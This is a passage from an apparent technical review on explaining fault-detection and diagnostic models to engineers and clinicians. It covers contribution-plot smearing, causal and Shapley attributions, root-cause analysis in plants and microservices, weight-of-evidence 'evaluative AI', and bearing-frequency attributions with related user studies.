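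A different layout can produce the same bars but point to the wrong sensor. Suppose pipes A and B carry equal flows into a third pipe, where the temperature is normally the average of the two. If the sensor on pipe A reads 6 degrees too high, the temperatures closest to the readings that fit this rule leave residuals of −2 for the mixed flow and 1 for each inlet. The bars are again 4, 1 and 1, but the tallest is now for the mixed-flow sensor, which is working correctly. That sensor would have the tallest bar whichever of the three failed.

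Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, demonstrated smearing with a model built from 45 normal batches of an industrial process. They made one temperature and one pressure jump halfway through a simulated batch and kept a second temperature exactly on target, but the second temperature still had large residuals. They found a way to stop errors from spreading backwards and forwards in time, but not from one sensor to another. They advised interpreting contribution plots with care and using engineering knowledge of the plant.

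In a 2008 conference paper, Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, proved that a plain contribution plot can favour the wrong sensor however large the error is. They proposed measuring how far *Q* would fall if the software could adjust one sensor's reading freely and leave the others alone:

$$\mathrm{RBC}_i=\frac{r_i^2}{m_i}$$

The divisor $m_i$ is the fraction of an error in sensor *i* that remains in its own residual. In the mixing example, a 6-degree error on pipe A leaves a residual of 1 there, so $m_i$ is one sixth.

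| Sensors | Actual error | Plain contributions | Reconstruction-based contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that agree | First reads 2 too high | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Three that agree | First reads 3 too high | 4, 1, 1 | 6, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Mixed flow, pipe A, pipe B | Pipe A reads 6 too high | 4, 1, 1 | 6, 6, 6 |

In the mixing example, the uncorrected contributions rank the wrong sensor first, and the correction makes all three contributions equal. A tie is the right answer because an error of 6 on either inlet or of 3 on the mixed flow would break the rule equally. Alcala and Qin prove that, when a single sensor has an error much larger than normal variation, no other sensor's contribution exceeds its own. This allows ties, although they describe their method as guaranteeing that the faulty sensor has the largest contribution.

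They then simulated 2,000 errors of random size, each in one of six sensors. Among the errors that *Q* detected, the plain contributions to *Q* ranked the faulty sensor first in 78.3 per cent of cases, and the corrected ones in 90.9 per cent. Switching to a score that combined *Q* and its companion helped even more. The plain contributions to that score were right for 95.3 per cent of the same errors, and the corrected ones for 97.9 per cent.

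Each of these simulated faults was an error in one sensor, and the process itself did not change. When the process is at fault, many readings really do change, and correcting for smearing does not show which changed first. Westerhuis and colleagues give an example from a simulated reactor that makes synthetic rubber, in which impurities enter with the feed halfway through a batch. The plant has no sensor for impurities, so the tall bars are those for the temperatures of the reactor, cooling water and jacket, and for the rate of energy release. To trace the fault to the feed, the researchers looked at the measured values over time. The reactor had cooled slightly and the cooling system had then warmed to compensate, while the feed temperature was normal. Something in the reactor must therefore have slowed the reaction, as an impurity would.

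They already knew the answer, which makes such reasoning easier. Still, both sides of the argument can use the example. Someone who wants only a short list can say that the bars led the experts to the right readings and the experts worked out the rest. Someone who wants causes can reply that the experts did so with a causal graph in their heads, and that an operator without one might have started repairing the cooling system.

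### How a common effect can reverse a sign

Shapley values can mislead an expert even when the model is perfect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a patient who ignores instructions and eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose depends on both breakfast and diabetes:

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U$$

*G* is the glucose reading and *C* is the carbohydrate eaten. *Y* is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for anyone else, and *U* is random variation with a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast does not affect who has it. Carbohydrate averages 60 grams, with a standard deviation of 25.

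If a patient ate 100 grams at breakfast and has a glucose reading of 150, someone who knows only the reading should put the chance of diabetes at 0.922. Learning about the large breakfast should lower that estimate to 0.566, because the breakfast accounts for part of the glucose. The Shapley formula averages over both orders of learning the two facts.

| Order | Change from glucose | Change from breakfast |
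|---|---|---|
| Glucose, then breakfast | +0.772 | −0.356 |
| Breakfast, then glucose | +0.416 | 0 |
| Average | +0.594 | −0.178 |

Breakfast gets a share of −0.178, although a large breakfast does not protect anyone from diabetes. Statisticians call glucose a collider here because breakfast and diabetes both affect it. Two unrelated causes become associated once someone knows the value of their common effect. The negative share correctly describes the evidence, since knowing about the breakfast makes diabetes less likely given the glucose reading, and is wrong only if the reader takes it for an effect of breakfast on diabetes.

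A clinician would probably see that this conclusion is absurd. The error in Martin and Haufe's next example is harder to notice. In a simulated model with glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index, a high body mass index receives a negative share, although it raises the risk of diabetes. An engineer may not know enough to recognise a similar error. If a hot pump room and a damaged bearing both raise the bearing temperature, a fault model should give a lower estimate of damage for the same bearing temperature when the room is hot. An engineer who sees the negative share for room temperature could conclude that heat is good for the pump.

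Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the other inputs as if someone had set them. The notation *do*(*S*) means that an outside intervention fixes the variables in *S*, which removes the influence of their usual causes:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(S)]$$

If a doctor had brought the patient's glucose to 150 with an infusion, the reading would carry no information about diabetes, and learning about breakfast would not change its probability. Breakfast's share is therefore zero, and glucose's share stays at 0.594. The two shares no longer add up to 0.416, the difference between this patient's probability and the average. Shapley shares are easy to read because they add up to that difference, and a display built on these values would lose that advantage.

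The remedy also requires a causal graph that leaves out no common cause, and engineers seldom have a known graph or data from which an algorithm can recover one. Martin and Haufe had both in their tests. They first used 3,000 randomly generated linear systems, in which the random variation had a form that let an algorithm recover the graph from the data. Adding a collider as context usually changed an input's importance under the ordinary calculation and left it unchanged under theirs. They also used measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph biologists already knew. One protein had a slightly positive association with the target by itself, but the ordinary calculation gave it a mixed or negative relevance. Their calculation restored the positive sign.

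Looking at each input separately would also avoid the false sign without a graph. But it would miss faults that appear only in a combination of inputs, such as an open valve while its pump is off, when either state alone is normal.

### Three questions a Shapley share can answer

The main variants of the Shapley value differ in what they assume about the inputs that are absent. Let $f$ be the model, $x_S$ the known readings and $X_{\bar S}$ the remaining readings, over which the calculation averages:

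$$\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{marginal}}(S)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\\
v_{\text{conditional}}(S)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\\
v_{\text{causal}}(S)&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Marginal values show which of the numbers fed into the model moved its output. Conditional values show how much knowing a reading changes what one expects the model to output. Causal values show how the output would change if someone set a quantity in the real system and the consequences spread to the other readings.

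In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal values using the example of a model that copies its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional values credit each input with 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. Marginal values credit the first input with 0.5 and the second with 0. Janzing and colleagues treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and deliberately leave aside how the measured quantities influence one another outside the computer. Marginal values are therefore suitable for checking a model, but they don't show how a disturbance spreads through a plant.

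Heskes, Claassen and colleagues object in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) that marginal values leave out root causes that act through other variables. Their formulas apply to the pump. Suppose the plant adds a flow meter to the grease line. A new model raises its estimate by 0.02 for each degree of excess bearing temperature but does not use the grease flow. Each missing unit of grease flow heats the bearing by 2 degrees on average. The flow is now 10 units low and the bearing is 22 degrees too hot, so the estimate is 0.44 above average.

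Suppose that the plant had instead put a thermometer on the pump's casing, which the bearing heats, and that its readings had the same statistical relation to bearing temperature.

| Variant | Grease flow / bearing temperature | Casing temperature / bearing temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 / 0.44 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Conditional | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.24 |
| Causal | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0 / 0.44 |
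| Causal, adding causes before their effects | 0.40 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.44 |

Only the causal variants distinguish the blocked grease line, which causes the bearing to heat up, from the casing, which is hot because the bearing is. The variant in the last row would best help a technician find the blocked line. Heskes and colleagues say the choice between the two causal variants depends on context, but they cite research suggesting that people tend to blame the first event in a chain. The marginal variant, which SHAP software commonly computes, would give this technician no reason to check the grease.

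Adding a causal graph to the calculation still doesn't make it a diagnosis. Martin and Haufe found that the values of Heskes and colleagues again give breakfast a negative share, because these values describe the model's output. With glucose fixed at 150, a larger breakfast does lower the output of a good model. Most fault detection has a similar problem, since models infer faults from their effects. Bearing temperature gets a causal share because cooling the bearing would lower the model's estimate, even though it would not repair the ring.

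Shapley values have also drawn criticism as an account of the model alone. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that exact values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. One of their small logical functions could describe a model that uses sensor A at full load and sensor B at part load, and raises an alarm if the sensor in use is high. At full load, with A normal and B high, it raises no alarm, and B has no effect on that output. If all combinations of inputs are equally likely, B still gets a Shapley value of 0.125 towards an alarm. This value can be defended as an average over both loads, since B matters at part load, but an engineer investigating one particular output would hardly expect it to be an average.

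### Tracing a disturbance through a causal graph

Root cause analysis on a causal graph explains the abnormal measurement rather than the fault model's output. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) introduced the method's basic idea, the conditional outlier, which is a value that is surprising even given the values of its direct causes. A very high reactor temperature is not a conditional outlier if the loss of cooling water fully accounts for it.

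Suppose that in a chemical reactor a shortfall in cooling water raises the temperature, and temperature raises the pressure. Engineers draw these two arrows and use records of normal operation to estimate how strong each influence is:

$$T=2W+N_T,\qquad P=T+N_P$$

*W* is the shortfall in cooling water, and *T* and *P* are the departures of temperature and pressure from normal. The terms $N_T$ and $N_P$ stand for everything else that affects temperature and pressure. In normal operation *W*, $N_T$ and $N_P$ all have a standard deviation of 1. One day a pressure alarm sounds.

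| | Cooling water | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from normal | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Same, in standard deviations | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Amount its direct causes account for | none | 2 | 10 |
| Unexplained remainder | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Part of the pressure rise that starts here | 2 | 8 | 1 |

A ranking by abnormality cannot separate temperature from pressure, because both are about 4.5 standard deviations from normal. The graph can, because it shows that temperature accounts for nearly all of the pressure's deviation, while the cooling water accounts for only a fifth of the temperature's. Something that affects temperature has therefore changed between the cooling water and the thermometer. An engineer who trusted the ranking might start with the pressure relief valve, but one who used the graph would check the heat exchanger first.

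Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a general method in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, a later paper with almost the same title. The method replaces the simple sum in the table with an outlier score, which measures how extreme the target reading is. It expresses the target in terms of the unexplained part of each upstream variable. It then calculates how far the score would fall if some of these parts had taken ordinary values, and divides the fall among them with the Shapley formula. They applied the method to extreme river flows, where the direction of the arrows is fairly clear because water moves downstream.

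This procedure closely resembles Rasmussen's topographic search, since both look for a part whose output does not follow from its input. An expert could therefore check the result with a few measurements. The result is also only a location. It points to the heat exchanger but does not distinguish scale on its tubes from a leak, or either of these from a bad thermometer. (*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) extends the approach to separate measurement errors from real changes in the system.)

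The method depends on strong assumptions. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) points out that it assumes the relationships represented by the arrows do not change. If scale on the tubes makes the reactor more sensitive to a shortage of water, the number 2 in the equation has changed, but the calculation treats the difference as an unexplained rise in temperature. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in an early version of *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, raise a more serious problem. The calculation relies on the fitted equations in conditions where normal operation provided little or no data. An equation fitted between 340 and 350 degrees may be badly wrong at 400.

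In the published version of a more recent paper, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) define the root cause as the causal mechanism that changed, and note that an engineer often has only one abnormal sample to find it from. They prove that a weak anomaly is unlikely to cause a stronger one when at most one route connects any two variables. This justifies starting with the most abnormal readings even without fitted equations, but it would not identify the root cause in the reactor case, where two readings are almost equally abnormal.

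Feedback is another obstacle, because the standard method needs a graph without loops and most plants have many controllers, which create loops. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows how to produce a short list of candidates without knowing the graph, provided that the relations are linear and the disturbance is strong and spreads by the usual rules. The list contains the true root causes and any of their direct causes that share a loop with them. This causal approach therefore also gives a short list, but with a proof that the list includes the root causes under these conditions.

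### Tests with known faults in software

Most tests of these methods use software, because researchers can break a program on purpose and know what they broke. Large online services consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. A failure in one spreads to others, much as a disturbance spreads through a plant. Usually, one algorithm learns a causal graph from measurements such as processor load and response time, and another searches the graph for the origin of the failure.

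In *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems*, Pham (2026) evaluated nine algorithms for learning causal graphs and 21 methods for finding root causes. The common graph-learning algorithms had trouble with large graphs and with determining the direction of arrows, and good results on artificial data did not reliably carry over to real systems. The table shows results for Train Ticket, a test system of 64 services. Pham injected six kinds of fault into it, such as an overloaded processor or lost network packets. All the methods in the table used the same kind of measurements.

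| Method | Learns a causal graph | Faulty service ranked first | Faulty service in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | No | 67% | 82% |
| CIRCA | Yes | 32% | 47% |
| CausalRCA | Yes | 22% | 47% |
| MicroCause | Yes | 10% | 22% |
| RCD | Yes | 9% | 13% |

BARO tests how much each measurement changed when the failure began. Pham developed BARO and so may have given it more care than the competing methods, but the gap between their results is wide.

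Causal analysis did better as one step among several. Pham's TORAI method first groups services by how severe their symptoms are, then looks for causes within each group. With measurements, logs and records of requests, its causal step alone ranked the faulty service first in 10 per cent of the Train Ticket failures. Ranking by severity alone did so in 71 per cent, and the full method in 77 per cent. The causal step added at most 6 percentage points to severity alone, because the full method also included another statistical test.

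Pham also tested the methods on ten real failures from an internet provider with more than 50 million users, whose engineers had confirmed the causes. TORAI ranked the faulty component in its top three all ten times, BARO nine times, CIRCA five times and RCD twice. BARO ranked it first seven times and TORAI six times. Ten failures are too few to choose between BARO and TORAI, but they confirm that CIRCA and RCD, the two purely graph-based methods, perform poorly outside the laboratory.

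These results are strong evidence against graphs that an algorithm learns from measurements, but much weaker evidence about graphs that engineers draw. CIRCA's designers intended it to use knowledge of the system, but Pham ran it on the production failures with a graph learned from the data. Simple rankings may also work unusually well on software. They did much worse on the industrial faults that Muhammad and colleagues tested, partly because of control loops. Graphs can help more in industrial plants, where researchers have tested them less.

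### Who draws the graph

Sceptics of this view reply that good graphs take too much work. With *d* variables there are *d*(*d* − 1) possible arrows, so the 3,614 parameters in the semiconductor study allow about 13 million, too many for anyone to consider one at a time. Engineers can rule out most of them from the order of production or the layout of the pipes, but they still have to decide about the rest and update the graph when the plant's equipment changes.

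Learning the arrows in a causal graph from sensor data takes less work but changes what they mean. *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) relies on Granger causality, in which one signal "causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. If a downstream sensor responds faster than an upstream one, its readings can help predict the upstream sensor's, and the arrow then points the wrong way. *Root-KGD* (2024) takes an intermediate approach, combining reconstruction-based contributions with a knowledge graph of known relations between the parts of a plant, so that the structure does not have to come from the statistics.

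A wrong graph can mislead as badly as smearing does. If the reactor's cooling water fell short by 5 and temperature and pressure each rose by 10, a calculation using the correct graph would attribute the whole rise to the water supply. If the graph lacked the arrow from cooling water to temperature, the same calculation would attribute the whole rise to temperature and lead the engineer to a healthy heat exchanger, and the result would look just as certain. But an engineer can notice a missing arrow by inspecting the graph, whereas a contribution plot has nothing comparable to inspect.

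The hardest objection to answer is that the graph comes from the same experts who will read the explanation. If they know that cooling water affects temperature, they could have worked out the answer themselves, and if they don't know it, the arrow will be missing. This objection is persuasive when an experienced engineer has three variables and time to think, but weaker for a plant with hundreds of variables, where people may know every arrow and still be unable to combine them during an alarm. A graph also makes the knowledge of the most experienced engineers available to a new operator on the night shift. The graph's value depends on how often experts fail because they lack a piece of knowledge, and how often because they can't combine what they know in time.

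To measure this, researchers could introduce known faults into a pilot plant with working control loops and randomly assign operators to four displays: the alarm alone, the alarm with a contribution plot or SHAP chart, the alarm with a causal graph on paper, and the alarm with a computed trace through the same graph. Engineers who did not know the faults would draw the graph beforehand, and the researchers would record how many hours this took. Some of the faults should spread along routes that the graph lacks. The researchers would mainly measure how long operators took to find the fault and how often their first corrective action was right.

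If operators did as well with the paper graph as with the computed trace, the benefit would come from the engineers' knowledge, and a printed diagram would be enough. If only the trace helped, the calculation would be worth doing. If operators did as well with the plain chart as with either of these, even for faults hidden by control loops, plants would not need to draw graphs.

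## The view that explanations should test the expert's hypotheses in the terms of the trade

A third view is that an explanation should give evidence for and against each of the expert's hypotheses, in terms the trade already uses, such as the frequency of a vibration or the shape of a heart murmur. A causal trace can lead an engineer to a heat exchanger without showing what is wrong with it. The engineer then needs evidence to decide between several hypotheses.

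Testing the expert's hypotheses and using the terms of the trade are separate requirements, and a display can meet one without the other. It could compare several possible faults in units that nobody in the plant uses, or it could describe a single recommended fault in language familiar to engineers. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Much decision-support software recommends an answer and then justifies it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares such software to a friend called Bluster, who always announces a decision and defends it, even when unsure. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you propose to do and offers evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller's position paper argues for software that works like Prudence, which it calls "evaluative AI".

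Miller's scheme changes what the expert has to explain. To check a recommendation, an expert must work out why the model chose a damaged bearing, which is a question about software. In Miller's scheme, the expert tries to explain why the pump is shaking, and the hypotheses are faults. Asking the model why it preferred a bearing fault to a misaligned shaft doesn't help the expert in the same way, because the answer includes only the reasons against misalignment and none of the reasons for it.

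Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The software starts with seven possible conditions and highlights three as likely, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then request similar lists for melanoma.

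The idea draws on studies of how experts decide. Experts tend to reach a few likely options by intuition and then examine them one at a time, which is a form of abduction. Miller cites a 2003 study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. A screen should therefore let the expert commit early and then easily find the counter-evidence, rather than force equal attention to every fault.

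### Putting a number on the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a calculation based on the weight of evidence, an older statistical measure:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \bar h)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, $\bar h$ is all the other hypotheses together, and *x* is one observation. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weight to the hypothesis's log odds before the observation gives its log odds after it.

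The pump has the same three possible faults as before, and the same chances of showing peaks at the bearing's own frequencies. Suppose that strong vibration along the shaft appears in 60 per cent of misaligned pumps and 20 per cent of the others, and that the two signs occur independently for any given fault. The technician finds both signs.

| | Damaged bearing | Misaligned shaft |
|---|---|---|
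| Share of past cases | 30% | 50% |
| Weight of the peaks at the bearing's frequencies | +2.08 | −1.65 |
| Weight of the vibration along the shaft | −0.89 | +1.10 |
| Probability given both signs | 58.5% | 36.6% |

A recommendation would give only the words "damaged bearing" and perhaps the 58.5 per cent. The table also shows that one of the two signs counts against a damaged bearing and fits misalignment, so the technician has a reason to measure the alignment before ordering parts. But the calculation assumes that only one fault is present, and a misaligned shaft can wear out a bearing. A technician who knows this may suspect that misalignment damaged the bearing.

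Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 members of the public, who judged whether each of twelve houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three displays and chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the prediction, which stays hidden | Evidence for all three prices, no prediction |
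|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error of stated probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Compared with a plain recommendation, showing people evidence for every price cut their agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and raised their disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If the same rates held elsewhere, this approach would reduce mistakes only when the model is wrong at least 24 per cent of the time. The true threshold would be higher, because a person who rejects a wrong prediction can choose another wrong answer. The model in the experiment was wrong half the time. A fault classifier that a plant trusted enough to install would probably be wrong much less often, so technicians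 might make fewer mistakes with plain recommendations.

Estimating house prices also requires no special training, and Le and colleagues expect experts to use such a tool differently. Experts may gain more from the evidence because they can combine it with other knowledge, or they may ignore it.

### The frequencies of a damaged bearing

Ball bearings show why the units of an explanation matter. When a ball rolls over a crack in one of the rings, the impact makes the surrounding metal ring like a struck bell, at a high pitch that depends on the structure of the machine. Each following ball does the same. The rate of the impacts depends on which ring has the crack:

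$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}\,f_r\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right),\qquad f_{\text{inner}}=\frac{n}{2}\,f_r\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

The bearing has *n* balls of diameter *d*, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter *D*, the pitch diameter. The shaft turns $f_r$ times a second, and the balls press on the rings at the contact angle $\alpha$.

Suppose the bearing has 9 balls, the shaft turns 30 times a second, *d*/*D* is 0.2 and the contact angle is zero. The balls roll between a fixed outer ring and a moving inner one, so they travel round more slowly than the shaft, at 12 turns a second. They strike a crack in the outer ring 9 × 12 = 108 times a second. The inner ring turns with the shaft, 18 turns a second faster than the balls, so a crack there meets a ball 9 × 18 = 162 times a second. A peak at 108 Hz would lead an engineer to suspect the outer ring, and a peak at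 162 Hz the inner ring.

Many deep-learning models take in the raw recording instead. At 64,000 readings a second, impacts from the outer ring are about 593 readings apart and impacts from the inner ring about 395. An attribution over the recording gives a share to every reading, but no single reading can distinguish the two faults, because they differ only in the spacing of their impacts. The engineer would have to find that spacing in a noisy strip of coloured marks. An attribution over frequencies puts the share at 108 or 162 hertz, where the engineer can read it directly.

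### Moving an attribution into the engineer's units

The plant does not have to retrain its model to get such a chart. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, start from the envelope spectrum, which engineers have long used to diagnose bearings. To compute it, software traces how the loudness of the ringing rises and falls, then measures how often it does so. Decker and colleagues split a recording into this spectrum, *z*, and the remaining phase information, *r*, from which they can rebuild the recording exactly. They then put the rebuilding step in front of the unchanged model *f*:

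$$\tilde f(z;r)=f\bigl(\mathcal F^{-1}(z)\cos r\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns a spectrum back into a signal. The combined model gives the same output as the original model, but its inputs are now frequencies, so SHAP or any similar method can assign each frequency a share of the output.

Decker and colleagues used this to compare three neural networks trained on artificially damaged bearings turning at 1,500 revolutions a minute. Each network found more than 99 per cent of the faults in the training data. They then tested the networks on bearings with realistic damage, at the same speed and at 900 revolutions a minute. They also tested a simple rule that reports a fault when enough of the envelope's energy lies at the outer ring's frequency and its multiples.

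| | Faults found at the same speed | Faults found at the lower speed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95.6% | 58.1% |
| Recurrent network | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Simple envelope rule | 75.1% | 84.4% |

For faults that the simple rule could detect, the convolutional network had the largest share of its attribution at the frequencies an engineer would check, followed by the recurrent network. This ranking matched the models' performance on realistic damage, so the attributions separated models that had looked equally good in training. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The simple rule found more faults at the lower speed than any network, although the researchers had tuned its threshold separately for each dataset and about a third of its alarms at that speed were false.

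For faults without the classic peaks, all three networks gave much less weight to the expected frequencies, so they must have been using other signs. Explanations in the engineer's units help least in these cases. When the weight is scattered over unfamiliar frequencies, an engineer cannot tell whether the model has found a real symptom that the trade has no name for or has learned a quirk of the test rig.

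The envelope spectrum also leaves out the pitch of the ringing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) warn in *CS-SHAP* that an attribution over only one kind of frequency can mislead, because different faults can have the same frequency. Suppose the pump and its motor have identical bearings on the same shaft. A cracked outer ring in either would produce 108 impacts a second, but the pump's housing might ring at 3,000 Hz and the motor's at 5,000 Hz. Chen and colleagues cut the recording into short windows, measure the energy at each pitch in each window, and calculate how often that energy rises and falls. The result is a map of pitch against impact rate. Because they keep the phase, they can turn the map back into a recording for the model, so SHAP can assign shares to points on the map. In the example, a technician who saw a large share at a pitch of 3,000 Hz and an impact rate of 108 Hz would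 check the pump.

Chen and colleagues validated their method on three datasets. Such tests can show that the shares fall at the right frequencies, but only a trial with technicians could show that the method helps them open the right housing sooner.

### Asking a model about a concept

Before trusting a model with any alarm, an engineer may also want to know whether it has learned what a cracked outer ring sounds like. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, test this using two sets of simulated signals. One set contains ringing that repeats at the outer ring's frequency, and the other contains ringing that repeats at random frequencies. They feed both sets to the network and look for a direction in its internal activity that separates them. That direction represents the concept "repeats at the outer ring's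 frequency". They then count how often, for real recordings of outer-ring faults, a small step in that direction raises the network's score for this fault.

A result of 0.9 would mean the concept pushes the model the right way in 90 per cent of those recordings. The score describes how the model treats a whole class of faults, so it is more useful to someone choosing a model than to a technician with one noisy pump. The method also works only if a straight boundary separates the two sets inside the network. Only two of the five types of network that Decker and colleagues tried separated them consistently well. An engineer who did not know to check this could mistake a score from one of the other three for a meaningful one.

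*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that finds concepts in an image and calculates their weight of evidence for each possible diagnosis. The paper demonstrates the tool on skin cancer. The tool resembles the screen Miller sketched a year earlier.

### What clinicians made of explanations in their own terms

Medical students learn to recognise heart murmurs partly from diagrams that plot loudness over a heartbeat. A narrowed aortic valve typically produces a murmur that swells and fades, which textbooks draw as a diamond. A leaking mitral valve typically produces a murmur of even loudness, which they draw as a flat band. In *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations*, Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2025) built these shapes into DiagramNet, a model that diagnoses heart conditions from recordings. It evaluates how well each candidate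 diagnosis fits the sound, selects the best fit and draws the murmur. The shape is part of DiagramNet's calculation, whereas Decker and colleagues analyse someone else's finished model.

DiagramNet predicted diagnoses better than the baseline models, so putting clinical knowledge into the model did not make it less accurate. In a qualitative study, medical students preferred its diagrams to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a recording that influenced the output. This is unsurprising, since they already knew how to read the diagrams, and it does not show that they would notice wrong diagnoses more often. DiagramNet explains its diagnoses in clinical terms, but it still chooses them itself. It is therefore more like Bluster, the adviser who recommends a decision and justifies it, than Prudence, who offers evidence for and against the expert's own hypotheses.

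Experienced physicians were harder to please. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, recruited eight from two German hospitals to judge ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has psychological origins. The physicians gave their own diagnosis and reasons, then rated three computer-generated arguments from 1 to 5. Each argument followed a fixed pattern:

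| Argument | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Two features of the case make this diagnosis the most likely |
| Counterfactual | If two features had been different, another diagnosis would be the most likely |
| Exclusion | Two features of the case make another diagnosis unlikely |

The counterfactual and exclusion arguments covered both alternative diagnoses, but the physicians found the simple attribution the easiest to understand and the most plausible. Most of them would not have used any of the three to explain a case to a colleague.

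In their own explanations, the experts most often described a case as typical of its diagnosis. Their next most common pattern was to exclude the other diagnoses, even though they rated this kind of argument poorly when software produced it. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same patterns for every case, however simple or ambiguous. So they may have objected less to exclusion itself than to software that applied a formula without judgement. None of the software's patterns could show that a case was typical. Past cases with their outcomes might do this better.

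The study is a weak test of Miller's proposal, because all three arguments defended the model's diagnosis and none gave evidence against it. It also could not show whether the arguments improved diagnosis, because all eight physicians were right in eight of the ten cases, and in the other two each physician was either right or gave no answer. Physicians who already knew the diagnosis probably had little use for evidence about rival hypotheses.

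### Missing hypotheses, lost time and false conviction

An expert who chooses which hypotheses to test may leave out the true one. Miller suggests that the software could add likely options, or wait for the expert's answer and step in only if the model's output strongly conflicts with it. Either would help only if the model can identify the fault the expert left out.

Physical units offer some protection here because a measurement can fail to match the number a formula predicts. Decker and colleagues allow for a difference of up to 2 per cent between real and calculated bearing frequencies, so in the example a cracked ring should produce a peak between about 106 and 110 Hz or between about 159 and 165 Hz. A strong peak at 120 Hz falls outside both ranges, which would give a technician who had considered only bearing faults a reason to look for another cause. Where the mains supply runs at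 60 Hz, that cause could be an electrical fault in the motor, which often produces vibration at twice the mains frequency.

Weighing several hypotheses also takes effort. The participants who judged house prices took no longer when they saw evidence for all three prices, but they had only six features to consider and were not responding to an alarm. Seven possible faults and twenty readings would produce 140 weights. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the expert has time to explore, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, accepts the same limits. The approach therefore doesn't suit an operator who has a minute to switch to the standby pump, but it could suit the technician who opens the housing afterwards. Even people who have time may avoid the work. Only three of more than 100 people at one of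 Miller's talks preferred Bluster, the easier tool, but Miller expects users to choose the easier tool and get worse results.

More worryingly, familiar terms may make a wrong output more convincing. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the price was high. Seeing every hypothesis did not help them avoid this mistake, because the evidence was misleading.

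The seizure study shows how a well-meaning designer can add to this danger. When medical experts did not consider the model's most influential features relevant, Liedeker and colleagues replaced them in the attribution argument with less influential features that the experts did consider relevant. This would make an argument sound more sensible to a physician, and may partly explain why attribution arguments seemed the most plausible. It also removes the best sign that a model is relying on something irrelevant.

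A faithful translation into the expert's terms can instead expose a model's error. In one recording of a real outer-ring fault, the fully connected network failed to detect the damage, and its attribution highlighted several peaks unrelated to the expected frequency. An engineer could see from that chart that the network had relied on the wrong frequencies. Attribution shares over the raw readings could not have shown this. It therefore matters whether the familiar terms come from the model's calculation or from a designer's idea of what an expert expects to hear.

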